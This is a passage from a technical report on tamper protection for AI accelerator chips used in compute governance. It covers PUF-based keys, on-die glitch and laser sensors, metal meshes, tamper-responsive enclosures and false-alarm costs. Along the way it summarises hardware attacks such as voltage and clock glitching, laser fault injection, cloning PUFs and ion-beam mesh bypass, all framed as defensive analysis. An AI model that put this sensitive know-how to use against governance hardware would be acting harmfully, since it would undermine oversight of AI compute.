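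How fast the supply voltage rises can also affect the result. In simulations, Masoumian and colleagues varied the rise time from 1 to 50 microseconds and found slightly fewer errors with a slower rise. They could not control the rise time on the real boards. An accelerator has many separate supplies that switch on in sequence, so its designers should take these measurements in the server as well as on a factory tester.

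Test circuits are a more direct threat to secrecy. Engineers need to read and write every memory cell to find manufacturing faults, but anyone who can do this to an enrolled PUF can copy its pattern. The factory can test the block fully before enrolment and then permanently disable test access. Failure analysts would then be unable to use that access on returned chips, which adds to the dispute over override paths for diagnosis.

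### Enrolment, and who sees the data

If a factory tester reads the raw start-up pattern and calculates the helper data, the company running the tester can learn every chip's key. Enrolment inside the chip avoids this. Microchip's *PUF Operations* describes a block that creates helper data on command, to be stored in permanent memory. Another command later uses these data to rebuild the key, and a stop command removes all key material afterwards. Neustadter and colleagues point out that with enrolment inside the chip, factories need no secure equipment for injecting root keys.

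Anyone may read the helper data, but the chip has to detect changes to them. An owner who erased them would disable the chip's identity. An attacker who altered them a little at a time and noted which changes made the key fail could learn something about the pattern. Re-enrolment would give the chip a new key that matches no certificate, so a governance chip should allow it only under the authoriser's control.

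When a meter signs its reports, only the public half of its key has to leave the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. The factory never sees the private key, so it can't leak it, but it could certify a false public key. An attacker on the production line who substituted their own public key would get a valid certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, and could sign any usage report in its name. Outside parties therefore need some control over the certificates as well as confidence in the PUF.

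In the off-switch variant where each block holds an AES key, the authoriser needs a copy of each key to make licences, so the keys have to leave the chip once, in a trusted facility. One PUF could generate the keys for all 10,000 blocks and replace the 16 antifuse arrays that would otherwise store them. However, an attacker who extracted the PUF's root key would have every block's key on that chip.

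Pairing an accelerator with a separate flash chip or guarantee processor also requires a shared secret. MIT's *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* reports an experimental way for a trusted foundry to give two chips the same fingerprint. The researchers call it a preliminary trial.

### Caliptra as an example

Caliptra is an open root of trust for data-centre chips, published as hardware code and firmware that companies can build into their own designs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification gives each chip a 512-bit secret seed, stored encrypted in fuses. At a cold start, the hardware decrypts the seed with a key accessible only to the hardware, derives the chip's identity key from the seed, and then clears the decrypted value.

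That second key may be the same for every chip of a given type, or it may come from a PUF on each chip, which is the specification's preferred option. An attacker who extracts a shared key from one chip only has to read the fuses of the others. If each chip has a PUF, the attacker has to recover a different key from every chip, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to falsify reports from thousands of them. Synopsys says its SRAM PUF can supply the second key, the seed or both.

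Chips that use a PUF still need setup at the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* requires the manufacturer to program a bank of fuses and obtain an identity certificate for each chip. According to the specification, an attacker in the supply chain could impersonate a chip that uses the first version of Caliptra by sending their own request for an identity certificate to the manufacturer's certificate authority. The second version protects the integrity of the requests that Caliptra generates.

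Caliptra also lets a buyer add fresh random bits after delivery, so that someone who stole the seed earlier cannot derive the new identity key. This protects an honest buyer against a dishonest supplier. A regulator may face a dishonest buyer, so it would have to rely on the factory identity or witness the registration of the new one. The specification also does not cover attacks that open the package, so a governance chip built on Caliptra would need further protection against them.

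### Where a PUF gives no protection

An SRAM PUF protects a key while the chip is switched off, but the chip must rebuild the key to use it. Stangherlin notes that attackers can extract a PUF-derived key by measuring power consumption, so the signing circuit needs the same defences as one with a stored key.

A PUF does not protect against attacks that need no key. For example, an owner can force the wire that signals "valid licence" to the right voltage, regardless of where the chip's keys came from. Petrie's main off-switch design stores no secret, so it would gain little from a PUF. PUFs benefit features that must prove their identity or sign measurements, such as a usage meter or a guarantee processor.

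A PUF also cannot keep a count, because it always gives the same key and so holds no record of what the chip has done. If the chip encrypts a usage total with this key and stores it in external flash memory, the total still needs protection against replay.

Attackers may also be able to copy the pattern itself. Moore reports that Hunt-Schroeder developed the self-destructing PUF after hearing that researchers had cloned SRAM PUFs with a scanning electron microscope. The circuit permanently destroys the pattern by applying 2.5 volts to parts designed for less than 1 volt, which breaks narrow wires, as in an eFuse, and punctures the transistors' insulation, as in an antifuse. The owner of a retired accelerator could use this to prove that its key no longer exists. As a defence against tampering, however, it works only if the chip has power and something has detected the attack.

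## Tamper sensors and metal meshes on the die

The detectors that a self-destructing PUF depends on can sit on the die, where they need nothing from the package. A detector measures something that an attack would disturb, raises an alarm when the reading crosses a threshold, and triggers a response, such as erasing keys or restarting the chip. The response has to finish before the attack succeeds, as Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *NonSense*.

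### Supply voltage and clock

If the supply voltage drops, the gates slow down and a signal may reach the next register after the clock tick. The signal can also be late if someone makes the clock tick early. Either way, the register may store a wrong value. A detector can therefore test for late signals instead of measuring the voltage.

Intel's tunable replica circuit detects drops in voltage with a chain of gates between two registers. A signal enters the chain at one clock tick, and the second register records whether it comes out on time. Engineers adjust the length of the chain so that the signal is late only when the voltage falls below a chosen threshold. Intel warns that if the detector is too sensitive, it will react to the ordinary voltage dips that a changing workload causes.

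The threshold voltage is the same for every chip of a product, but gate speed varies from chip to chip. The factory tester therefore measures the chain on each chip, calculates the right setting and writes it into fuses. Nemiroff and Tokunaga report in *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* that the first settings missed some voltage glitches. After recalibration, the detector caught glitches of every length tested and raised no false alarms. Riscure, a security laboratory hired by Intel, then failed to get past it with voltage, clock or electromagnetic attacks.

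Intel introduced a tamper detector in the chipset of its 12th-generation Core processors for PCs. An alarm resets only the chip's security engine, and everything else keeps running. The security engine is a commercial root of trust, but no maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have published a comparable test.

Nemiroff and Tokunaga chose a digital circuit partly because it is easy to move to new process nodes. Analogue detectors are more precise and can measure voltage and clock separately, but they are custom blocks and need new test silicon for each node.

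| Quantity | Built from standard cells | Custom block |
|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | Delay line or ring oscillator | Analogue voltage detector |
| Clock | Delay line | Lock signal of the circuit that generates the clock |
| Temperature | Delay line or ring oscillator, which also react to voltage and age | Thermal sensor with a converter to digital values |
| Light | Array of inverters, or ring oscillators | Sensors for light or for current in the silicon |

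*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a newer monitor that is built entirely from standard cells and needs no factory calibration. At power-on, the monitor takes 7 to 26 clock cycles to adjust a delay line to the width of a normal clock pulse. It then raises an alarm within the same cycle if a pulse is too short or too long compared with the delay line.

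On test chips at 65 nanometres, a pair of monitors detected all 12 kinds of clock glitch that the researchers defined when the tolerance was 400 picoseconds or less. At 500 picoseconds, eight of the 12 were indistinguishable from normal clock variation. The monitors also detected voltage glitches of 120 millivolts lasting nine nanoseconds.

He and colleagues also wrote software that generates the monitor for other nodes, and used it to design 28-nanometre versions, which they did not manufacture. The larger one takes up 459 square micrometres, so 10,000 copies would cover 4.6 square millimetres, or about 0.6% of a die the size of the H100's. If each drew 1.12 milliwatts, as the 65-nanometre monitor does at its top speed, together they would draw about 11 watts, less than 1% of the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne say Nvidia's B200 can give off. Accelerator designers could fit and power this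 many monitors, but they would first have to show that the circuit works at 3 or 2 nanometres.

### Temperature

Temperature also affects the speed of gates, so the same monitor can detect sudden heating or cooling. It raised an alarm when the researchers heated a chip from 25 to 122 °C with hot air, and again when they cooled one to −11 °C with freeze spray. It raised no alarm when the temperature rose by 2 °C per minute, because it continually adjusts the delay line to allow for slow changes.

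This readjustment prevents false alarms, but an attacker might exploit it by lowering the voltage so slowly that the monitor keeps adapting while the chip's logic slows to the point of failure. Cetin and colleagues recommend limiting how far the monitor can adjust itself.

A dedicated thermal sensor measures temperature more directly, but it can fail without raising an alarm. Cetin and colleagues ran an FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C with its supply voltage 20% too high, to imitate years of use. After 36 hours, the built-in sensor began to return the code for −273.15 °C. No alarm followed, perhaps because the alarm was set for high temperatures. A chip should therefore also reject readings that are impossible or have stopped changing.

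Sensors made from ordinary logic kept working in this test, but their readings drifted. A ring oscillator slowed by 2.6%. The output of a delay-line sensor fell by 44%, mostly in the first 100 hours, so a threshold set in the factory could become wrong early in a chip's life. Ageing delays signals, so a detector for late signals will tend to raise more false alarms, while one for early signals will tend to miss more attacks.

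Cetin and colleagues also review attacks that stop a chip from responding to tampering. In one, researchers dropped the supply voltage so fast that the clock stopped before the chip could erase its secrets, leaving them in memory. A circuit that erases keys without waiting for a clock tick would be harder to stop. Such attacks matter for a usage meter or guarantee processor that holds a signing key. They are less of a concern for Petrie's main off-switch, because it has no secret to extract and a chip does no computation while its clock is stopped.

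### Light

A laser pulse frees electric charge in the silicon, which briefly raises the voltage around the transistors it hits. Nagata, Miki and Miura (2022), in *Physical Attack Protection Techniques for IC Chip Level Hardware Security*, measured this effect on a test chip. When the laser was strong enough to flip stored bits, a sensor 30 micrometres away recorded a rise of more than 200 millivolts. They propose 200 millivolts as the alarm threshold.

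Each sensor is about the size of 2.6 simple logic gates, and an encryption circuit made on a 180-nanometre process contained 336 of them. When a sensor triggers an alarm, the chip short-circuits the encryption circuit's power supply within nanoseconds, before the circuit can output a faulty result.

Because the sensors have a short range, covering a whole accelerator would take a lot of them. With one every 60 micrometres, a die the size of the H100's would need about 226,000. But one of Petrie's licence-checking blocks would be about 20 micrometres across on that chip, so a single sensor beside each block might be enough. The range depends on the silicon, so designers would have to measure it again for each new process node.

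These sensors are analogue, but digital ones also exist. One design cited by He and colleagues, an array of standard inverters, adds as little as 3% to the area of the circuit it protects, compared with 20 to 28% for some earlier sensors. Researchers have also made an encryption circuit with an all-digital laser detector in Intel 4, a much newer process than most test chips in this field use.

### A mesh over the front of the chip

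Voltage, clock and temperature sensors do not detect a needle or an ion beam that touches a wire. To detect this, designers can cover a circuit with a tamper mesh, a net of fine wires in the upper metal layers. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) describes the usual version. A generator sends a changing pattern of bits through the mesh, and a comparator at the far end checks it against a copy sent through lower layers. If someone cuts a mesh wire or connects two, the patterns no longer match.

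An attacker who could predict the pattern sent through the mesh could send it to the comparator from outside, so the design in *Cryptographically secure shields* uses a cipher to make the pattern hard to predict. An attacker might also use an ion beam to add a bypass wire before cutting the mesh, or disable the comparator. Placing the wires close together makes a bypass harder, and the comparator should sit under the mesh.

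A mesh uses metal layers that the foundry already makes, so it needs no new process step. Thales sells a commercial version, *Active Shield*, as hardware code with layout scripts. The company says it typically adds less than 3% to the silicon area and uses five microwatts to protect two square millimetres. Thales lists silicon-proven versions at 110, 90, 65 and 55 nanometres, which are much larger nodes than those used for accelerators.

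The main drawback of a mesh on an accelerator would be the loss of wiring space, because a full mesh typically takes up an entire metal layer. A 1,200-watt chip running at 0.8 volts draws 1,500 amperes, all of which enters through the upper layers. The mesh would also need openings for the thousands of contacts that connect the die to the interposer.

A small mesh is much more realistic. A mesh of two square millimetres could cover a root of trust and a central usage counter, and would take up about 0.25% of a die the size of the H100's. Design software can also place shield wires over only the most sensitive signals, with overheads of about 3% in area and speed in one set of experiments. Neither approach would cover thousands of off-switch blocks, which would still have to rely on their large number for protection.

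### The exposed back of the silicon

Even a perfect mesh on the front of the die would not stop many attacks through the back, which is exposed because accelerators are mounted face down, with the bare silicon towards the cooling system. Mosavirik and Tajik say in *BackMon* that removing the heat sink now gives enough access for many laser and light-emission attacks, and that no countermeasure for the back of a chip is commercially available. Nagata and Miki (2024), in *Si Substrate Backside*, still call the back an emerging attack surface.

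The best-tested proposal is a long copper wire that zigzags across the back of the die. *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (Miki, Nagata and colleagues, 2020) describes a 130-nanometre chip with such a wire buried in it. A small current flows through the wire, and a detector made of three transistors and a one-bit store raises an alarm when the current stops. Cutting the wire with a laser set off the alarm at once. The copper also blocked infrared light and reduced the power of a signal leaking from the encryption circuit by a factor of about 440.

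The copper wire is 15 micrometres wide with gaps of 10 micrometres that let light through, so the most sensitive registers have to sit directly under the copper. The detector also does not work while the power is off, so it cannot stop someone who only wants to read antifuses and never has to switch the chip on again. Miki and colleagues consider the lack of detection during power-off harmless because the attacks they study need a running chip, and a cut wire would trigger the alarm at the next start.

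*A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips* describes a French design that combines a metal wire with structures that make the die break if someone grinds it thinner. Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues (2017) presented an earlier version in *Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs*. Its outer layer resists ion beams and blocks infrared light. In another approach, the chip shines light from its own transistors onto a reflective film on its back and checks how much returns.

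| Back-side protection | What manufacture must add | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Buried copper wire | Thinning the wafer to 40 micrometres, etching trenches and holes through the silicon, and filling them with copper | Process-step feature |
| Metal wire with structures that weaken the die | Etched cavities, a polymer filling, wiring and an opaque coating, all made with standard packaging techniques | Process-step feature, which a packaging plant could add |
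| Reflective film | A film on the back, and light sources and detectors on the die | Process-step feature with a custom block |
| Impedance monitoring | Nothing on the wafer, but each assembled board needs reference measurements | Logic-only feature, apart from storage for the measurements |

The first three would have to let through more than a kilowatt of heat, because an accelerator is cooled through its back. None of the prototypes was tested for this. Processes with backside power delivery might make a copper mesh easier to build, since they already put metal on the back.

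Impedance monitoring needs no new material. Impedance is the power network's opposition to a changing current, and removing a heat sink or fan alters it slightly. In Mosavirik and Tajik's design, logic on the chip draws current at many frequencies while ring oscillators measure the resulting voltage drops. On a 16-nanometre FPGA, the method detected each step of removing the cooling parts, at temperatures from −5 to 45 °C. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses on-die sensing to check whether someone has changed the dies or interposer inside a package.

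This method would be difficult to transfer to an accelerator. Two sets of measurements of the same untouched board differed by up to 2.12 milliohms, so the researchers could detect only larger changes. At 1,500 amperes, a resistance of 2.12 milliohms would cause a drop of 3.2 volts, four times the supply voltage in the example above. An accelerator's power network must therefore have far lower resistance, and the changes to detect would probably be far smaller too. A full scan also takes seconds, and replacing a broken fan might be mistaken for an attack.

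### False alarms in a large cluster

Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false alarms among their design goals but do not give a number. One false alarm per chip every ten years may sound infrequent. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, however, the daily number is:

100,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 27

That is one every 53 minutes. How much this matters depends on the response.

| Response to an alarm | Result of 27 false alarms a day |
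|---|---|
| Restart the security engine, as in Intel's design | 27 brief interruptions to security functions |
| Reset the usage allowance, as Petrie proposes | 27 chips stop each day until they get new licences |
| Erase the chip's identity key | 10,000 chips a year need new keys and certificates |
| Disable the chip permanently | 10,000 chips a year destroyed, worth $300 million at $30,000 each |

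Even the second response would be a nuisance, because one stopped chip can hold up a training run that uses thousands. If chips were permanently disabled instead, the owner would lose a tenth of the cluster every year.

If false alarms are to cause the loss of no more than 0.1% of chips a year, each chip can average only one false alarm per 1,000 years. If any of 10,000 sensors on a chip could trigger the response, each sensor could average only one per 10 million years. To be 95% confident before deployment that the rate per chip is below one per 1,000 years, engineers would need about 3,000 chip-years of testing without a false alarm, which would take 60 years with the 50 chips that He and colleagues tested.

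These figures assume that false alarms are independent. But a power failure or a broken cooling pump could set off thousands of detectors at once. If the response were permanent, the owner could lose a whole hall of accelerators.

A better design would respond to a single alarm with a reset and take stronger action only after several. Suppose each alarm resets the allowance and permanently burns one antifuse, and the chip locks after the tenth alarm. At one false alarm per ten years, the chance that a given chip reaches ten within five years is about 1 in 6 billion. An attacker who needed 1,000 attempts would cause 50 alarms even if the detectors caught only one attempt in 20. A faulty sensor could still cause ten alarms without an attack, so the authoriser should be able to lift the lock after an inspection.

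A mesh alarm can justify a stronger response than a voltage-glitch alarm, because a cut wire normally stays cut. The chip can repeat the mesh test many times before it acts, which rules out most momentary disturbances, but a voltage glitch ends before the chip can check it again.

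## Tamper protection built into the package

Banks already use hardware security modules that erase their secrets when someone breaks into the case. These small, protected computers store cryptographic keys and often come as cards that plug into a server. Buyers usually look for certification under FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

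*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the protection on two modules. The IBM module sits in a flexible polymer envelope with a conductive mesh printed on four layers. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometres apart. Opaque resin makes the envelope hard to remove, and the mesh layout differs from unit to unit, so an attacker can't use a map of one unit to work out where to drill into another. The module keeps its keys in battery-backed memory. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance and erases the keys when the resistance changes.

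HP's Atalla module is simpler, with two covers pressed tightly together. Prying them apart opens electrical connections on the circuit board. The mesh in the covers is a single loop, with tracks 1 millimetre wide and 1 millimetre apart. In a single layer with that pattern, only a hole at least 3 millimetres across is certain to cut through a track. Immler and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs a hole of 3 to 6 millimetres to open a chip's packaging from outside, so this mesh has little margin. The module still holds a FIPS level 4 certificate. It appears to differ from the level 3 version only in that it also erases its keys outside a set temperature range. A high FIPS rating is therefore weak evidence that a module could resist a government laboratory.

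The factory has to arm the battery-powered alarm before shipping, so heat, cold or vibration in transit can set it off. Manufacturers typically send the modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM rated one model to operate only between 10 and 35 °C.

An accelerator is much harder to enclose, mainly because of its heat. A standard expansion slot supplies at most 75 watts, whereas Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200. Accelerator hardware can also be much bigger. The cover that Immler and colleagues tested is 140 millimetres square, so two covers, one for each side of a board, have a total area of about 0.04 square metres. A 4U Supermicro server with eight B200s measures 449 × 174 × 895 millimetres, and its outer surface is 1.27 square metres, about 32 times as large.

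Price also matters more for AI chips. Certified modules typically cost thousands of dollars, but a bank needs only a few and buys them for their protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governance hardware should add no more than 1 to 2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, those limits would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000.

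### Meshes, radio and enclosures that act as keys

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to detect a breach. A mesh in the enclosure wall can measure resistance, as IBM's does, or capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store charge. A drill that damages a track changes the resistance. Capacitance can also change when a metal tool comes close, so it may give an earlier warning.

A system can also monitor the space inside the enclosure by radio. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes putting antennas inside a metal case to measure how signals travel between them at many frequencies. A foreign object changes how the signals reflect, and the system raises an alarm if a measurement differs too much from a reference recorded in a trusted place. A technician can open the case for repairs, close it and record a new reference, which is impossible with a sealed mesh.

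*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of radio-based tamper detection in a working desktop computer. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions. The system detected every insertion when its signals were spread over 7 gigahertz, but a band that wide can interfere with regulated frequencies. With a band of 20 megahertz, the system missed 77.2% of the insertions.

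The researchers also put a panel of 64 switchable reflectors in the case. At one frequency, the share of missed insertions in the narrow band ranged from 36 to 70% across 50 random settings of the panel. The panel can also make the reflections unpredictable to an attacker who has practised on a copy of the computer.

The researchers set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation they had measured without a needle. This ruled out false alarms in that data, so the perfect result in the wide band doesn't show how often they would occur over years of use. The measuring instrument was outside the case, and at its settings a sweep of 7,000 frequencies would take at least 0.7 seconds. Moving fans also disturb the signal. Petrie and Aarne add that tests of the original system used only metal probes, so a plastic or ceramic tool might be harder to detect.

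The enclosure can also be a physical unclonable function (PUF) and work without a battery. Immler and colleagues made their cover from flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce, and they warn that specialised envelopes may have only one supplier. The cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes, and manufacturing variation gives each cover its own pattern of capacitances. At start-up, a circuit underneath checks for cut or touching tracks, measures the capacitances and derives a key from them. This key decrypts the rest of the system's data. Drilling through the cover while the power is off changes the capacitances, so the circuit can't recover the key. The team evaluated 115 covers and aimed for security comparable to FIPS level 3.

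Like an SRAM PUF, the cover needs some tolerance for error, because temperature affects the readings. This tolerance may let a very small hole go undetected. The researchers designed the cover to detect holes of at least 300 micrometres, reasoning that a single smaller hole has little practical use for opening a chip.

Petrie and Aarne have further doubts about enclosure PUFs:

- Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. An attacker who drills while the chip is running might finish before the next PUF reading, so the enclosure needs active sensors as well.
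- Losing the key stops the accelerator only if the accelerator needs it to run. Designers could encrypt the firmware with it, but an attacker who got one unencrypted copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every captured chip.
- As with an SRAM PUF, an attacker might read the key while it is in use. A PUF that can produce many keys doesn't solve this, because stored data need the same key each time. The designers would have to arrange the enclosure so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF.

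### What the enclosure does after an alarm

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for any tampering to disable the accelerator permanently. The 2025 version makes this response optional. Whether the accelerator's die has to change depends on the method.

| Response | Change to the accelerator's die | What the attacker is left with |
|---|---|---|
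| Erase the keys | None, if a separate processor holds them in volatile memory | A working accelerator that can no longer prove its identity |
| Apply an excessive voltage from charged capacitors | None | A damaged accelerator, if the surge reaches critical circuits |
| Burn antifuse bits throughout the die | New circuits, from the next tape-out | A die that lacks the bit pattern it needs to run |
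| Ignite nanothermite, a reactive material, on the chip's surface | No new circuits, but new material on the die or in the package | A die with its critical parts destroyed by heat |

Key erasure is the simplest response to tampering, but cutting the power doesn't remove keys that are fused into the die, as the H100's are. An added guarantee processor could hold its own signing key in battery-backed memory and erase that key instead. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any that stopped sending it.

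Overvoltage suits existing accelerators because the capacitors can go on the circuit board. The surge has to overcome a power network designed to keep the voltage steady, so each board would need destructive testing to show that the response works. Antifuses are more precise. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing thousands or millions of antifuse bits throughout the die, with the logic designed to run only if they have the right pattern. An alarm would burn them and spoil the pattern, provided the high voltage this requires is still available during the attack.

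Explosives are another possibility. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports mixed results from destruction tests on Nvidia's P100, an older accelerator, and lists permits, staff training and safe containment among the obstacles. Few data centres would accept such a device, given the false-alarm rates discussed earlier.

### Getting the heat out

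The enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cooler, or it can surround both. Petrie and Aarne say that in the first position it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a flat layer is the power times the thickness, divided by the conductivity times the area. The B200's two processor dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres. If all the heat passed evenly through a polymer film 25 micrometres thick, with a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the difference would be:

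1,200 × 0.000025 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 94 °C

An ordinary polymer mesh above the dies would raise the temperature more than a chip that already runs hot could tolerate. A layer of silicon 100 micrometres thick would add only about 0.6 °C, because silicon conducts heat hundreds of times better than polymer. An additional joint filled with thermal paste might add another 7 or 8 °C. A mesh on silicon could therefore work, but making one would require wafer processing similar to that for the buried copper wire described earlier.

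If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to carry the heat out through the enclosure wall. Removing 1,200 watts with a coolant that warms by 15 °C takes about 66 litres of air or 19 millilitres of water per second. At ordinary flow speeds, the air needs an inlet and an outlet of roughly 130 square centimetres each, while the water fits through a tube with a 5-millimetre bore.

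Air cooling therefore leaves an attacker much larger openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and monitoring the foam's shape by radio. For liquid cooling, they suggest a similar barrier in the tubes, or a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Liquid cooling also allows a smaller enclosure. Supermicro's air-cooled server for eight 1,000-watt B200s is about 444 millimetres high (10 rack units), compared with 174 millimetres (4 rack units) for the liquid-cooled version.

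Power and data also have to cross the enclosure wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast links between chips as unsolved problems for tamper-proof enclosures. The processor dies and memory stacks fill most of the interposer, a cooler presses on them from above, and thousands of contacts connect the package to the board below. A mesh around the package would have to cover the underside too, with gaps for the contacts. Extra layers could also bend the package or weaken its joints, which would reduce packaging yield.

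A larger enclosure that also held the voltage converters would reduce the current that has to enter it. The B200's 1,200 watts could then enter at 48 volts and 25 amperes, instead of 0.8 volts and 1,500 amperes.

O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers had not yet tested anti-tamper methods extensively on high-performance AI chips. A recruitment post by jonathan h describes the start-up TamperSec's work on AI hardware enclosures with sensor layers and conductive traces. But nobody appears to have published a thermal test of a current accelerator running at full power inside a tamper-responsive enclosure.

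### Chip, board, tray or rack

The tamper-protection boundary can enclose one chip or many. Petrie and colleagues point out that one guarantee processor could manage several AI chips in a shared enclosure. Larger enclosures need less adaptation to each accelerator and can follow standard rack dimensions, but they are more likely to contain a part that breaks.

Petrie and Aarne cite 466 interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Hardware caused 78% of the unexpected ones. That makes at most about 360 hardware interruptions, or 15 per 100 accelerators per year. A restart resolves many such faults. If one in five required someone to open the enclosure, the annual rate of those faults would be 3% per accelerator. The table applies this assumed rate to Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell accelerators.

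| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Chance that at least one needs repair within five years | Cost of breaking into 10,000 accelerators, at $100,000 per enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 14% | $1 billion |
| Board | 2 | 26% | $500 million |
| Tray | 4 | 45% | $250 million |
| Rack | 72 | Almost 100%, with about 11 repairs expected | $14 million |

The $100,000 figure is hypothetical, and a rack might cost more to break into than a single package. Even so, the rack's protection would have to cost 72 times as much to defeat as a single package's to give the same security per chip. The rack also has a larger surface, with more room for flaws.

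Owners could install spares from the start and leave broken accelerators in place. Eleven spares for 72 accelerators would increase the number of chips by 15%, far above the 1 to 2% that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable in typical cases. They note that spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where central switches connect all the chips, than in the grid layout of Google's TPU accelerators, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

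The alternative is to open the enclosure under supervision, replace the part and set up new keys. Radio sensing allows this, and so would a mesh in a removable cover if an inspector checked and re-armed it. But each authorised opening gives a dishonest owner a chance to alter something.

A smaller tamper-protected boundary exposes more data links, which then need encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power this would take if the chip did the encryption itself. Encrypting its link to the host computer would take about 0.5%, its fast NVLink connections to other accelerators 3%, and all traffic to its memory 11%. A boundary around the whole package keeps the memory traffic inside, but NVLink traffic still crosses it. NVLink traffic also crosses a boundary around an NVL72 tray, because the switches are in separate trays, so only a boundary around the whole rack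 keeps it inside.

This drawback has become less serious since Petrie and Aarne wrote. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode that encrypts both the host link and NVLink. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A governance system would still need some control over the encryption keys to stop an owner from using them to hide a connection.

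MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, with maintenance doors and conduits for cables, air and water that bend through at least two right angles. Based on three weeks of research, it estimates that these parts, together with filters, jammers and sensors, would add up to less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The enclosure is meant to limit secret communication by an owner who wants to avoid getting caught, and it relies on guards and unannounced inspections. It would not erase a key or disable a chip if the owner openly broke the agreement.

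Petrie and Aarne favour layered protection, such as a protected chip inside a larger enclosure that keeps laboratory tools away from it. But they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find the cost per device, which matters most for a large fleet, hard to estimate. There is no publicly known break of the IBM and Private Machines products, but there is one of an older IBM module. The makers disclose little about how their protection works.

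### A separate security chiplet

A designer who can't change the main die or enclose a whole server could put the governance functions on a chiplet, a small separate die in the accelerator's package. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes an open-source chiplet beneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack already has a buffer die at the bottom that connects the memory layers to the rest of the package (Electronic Design, *HBM4 and SPHBM4*). A chiplet in this position could observe all the traffic between the accelerator and its memory. It could record snapshots, see the instructions sent to the accelerator, and recompute random samples to check that the accelerator did the work its owner declared.

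Bypassing such a chiplet would mean rebuilding the memory stack, which is much harder than unplugging a card from a server. The same design could serve several companies' accelerators, since they all use this kind of memory. The main die might need little change, but the memory makers would have to redesign and test their stacks. On an H100, the chiplet would also have to handle about 3 terabytes per second, roughly 23 times the traffic on the link to the host computer, and any delay it added would slow every memory access.

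A chiplet beside the processor could do a more modest job, such as checking licences and storing a usage count. It would not need the newest process node and could be made at 16 or 22 nanometres, where foundries already offer MRAM and RRAM. Either memory would let the chiplet update the count and keep it without power, and the accelerator's own wafers would need no extra process step. As with a separate flash chip, the main die would still need some logic and a stored key to check the chiplet's replies.

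A chiplet doesn't shield anything by itself. Encryption can protect the signals that pass between the chiplet and the processor through the interposer, but it can't stop an attacker from editing the main-die wire that allows computation to start.

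## How much physical protection different agreements need

Whether a governance feature needs protection beyond its own logic depends on who might attack it, whether they would mind getting caught, and whether anyone inspects the hardware. In their 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, the owner has little motive to attack the chip, so protection mainly has to prevent mistakes and simple tricks. In a covertly adversarial one, the owner will cheat if detection is unlikely. In an openly adversarial one, the owner will cheat without caring who notices. The "adversary" can be anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation.

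Policy proposals often don't specify how much physical protection an agreement needs. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that most work on governing AI models in use assumes the company will cooperate, follow procedures and return honest data. A mechanism that works under that assumption may fail if the chips' owner wants to hide something.

The need for secrecy limits the size of an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats its own government to involve only a few trusted employees, since each additional person might talk, and to alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. But Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens of people. A state secretly violating a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and a state that had openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands.

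### Reports about the past and promises about the future

Petrie and Aarne argue that a chip's physical protection should depend on what the chip has to guarantee. Tamper evidence is enough for a report on past use, because a false report is useful only while others believe it. For a promise about future use, they want a tamper response that disables the chip, since an owner who breaks the promise openly won't worry about leaving traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly describes tamper-proof chips as tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in.

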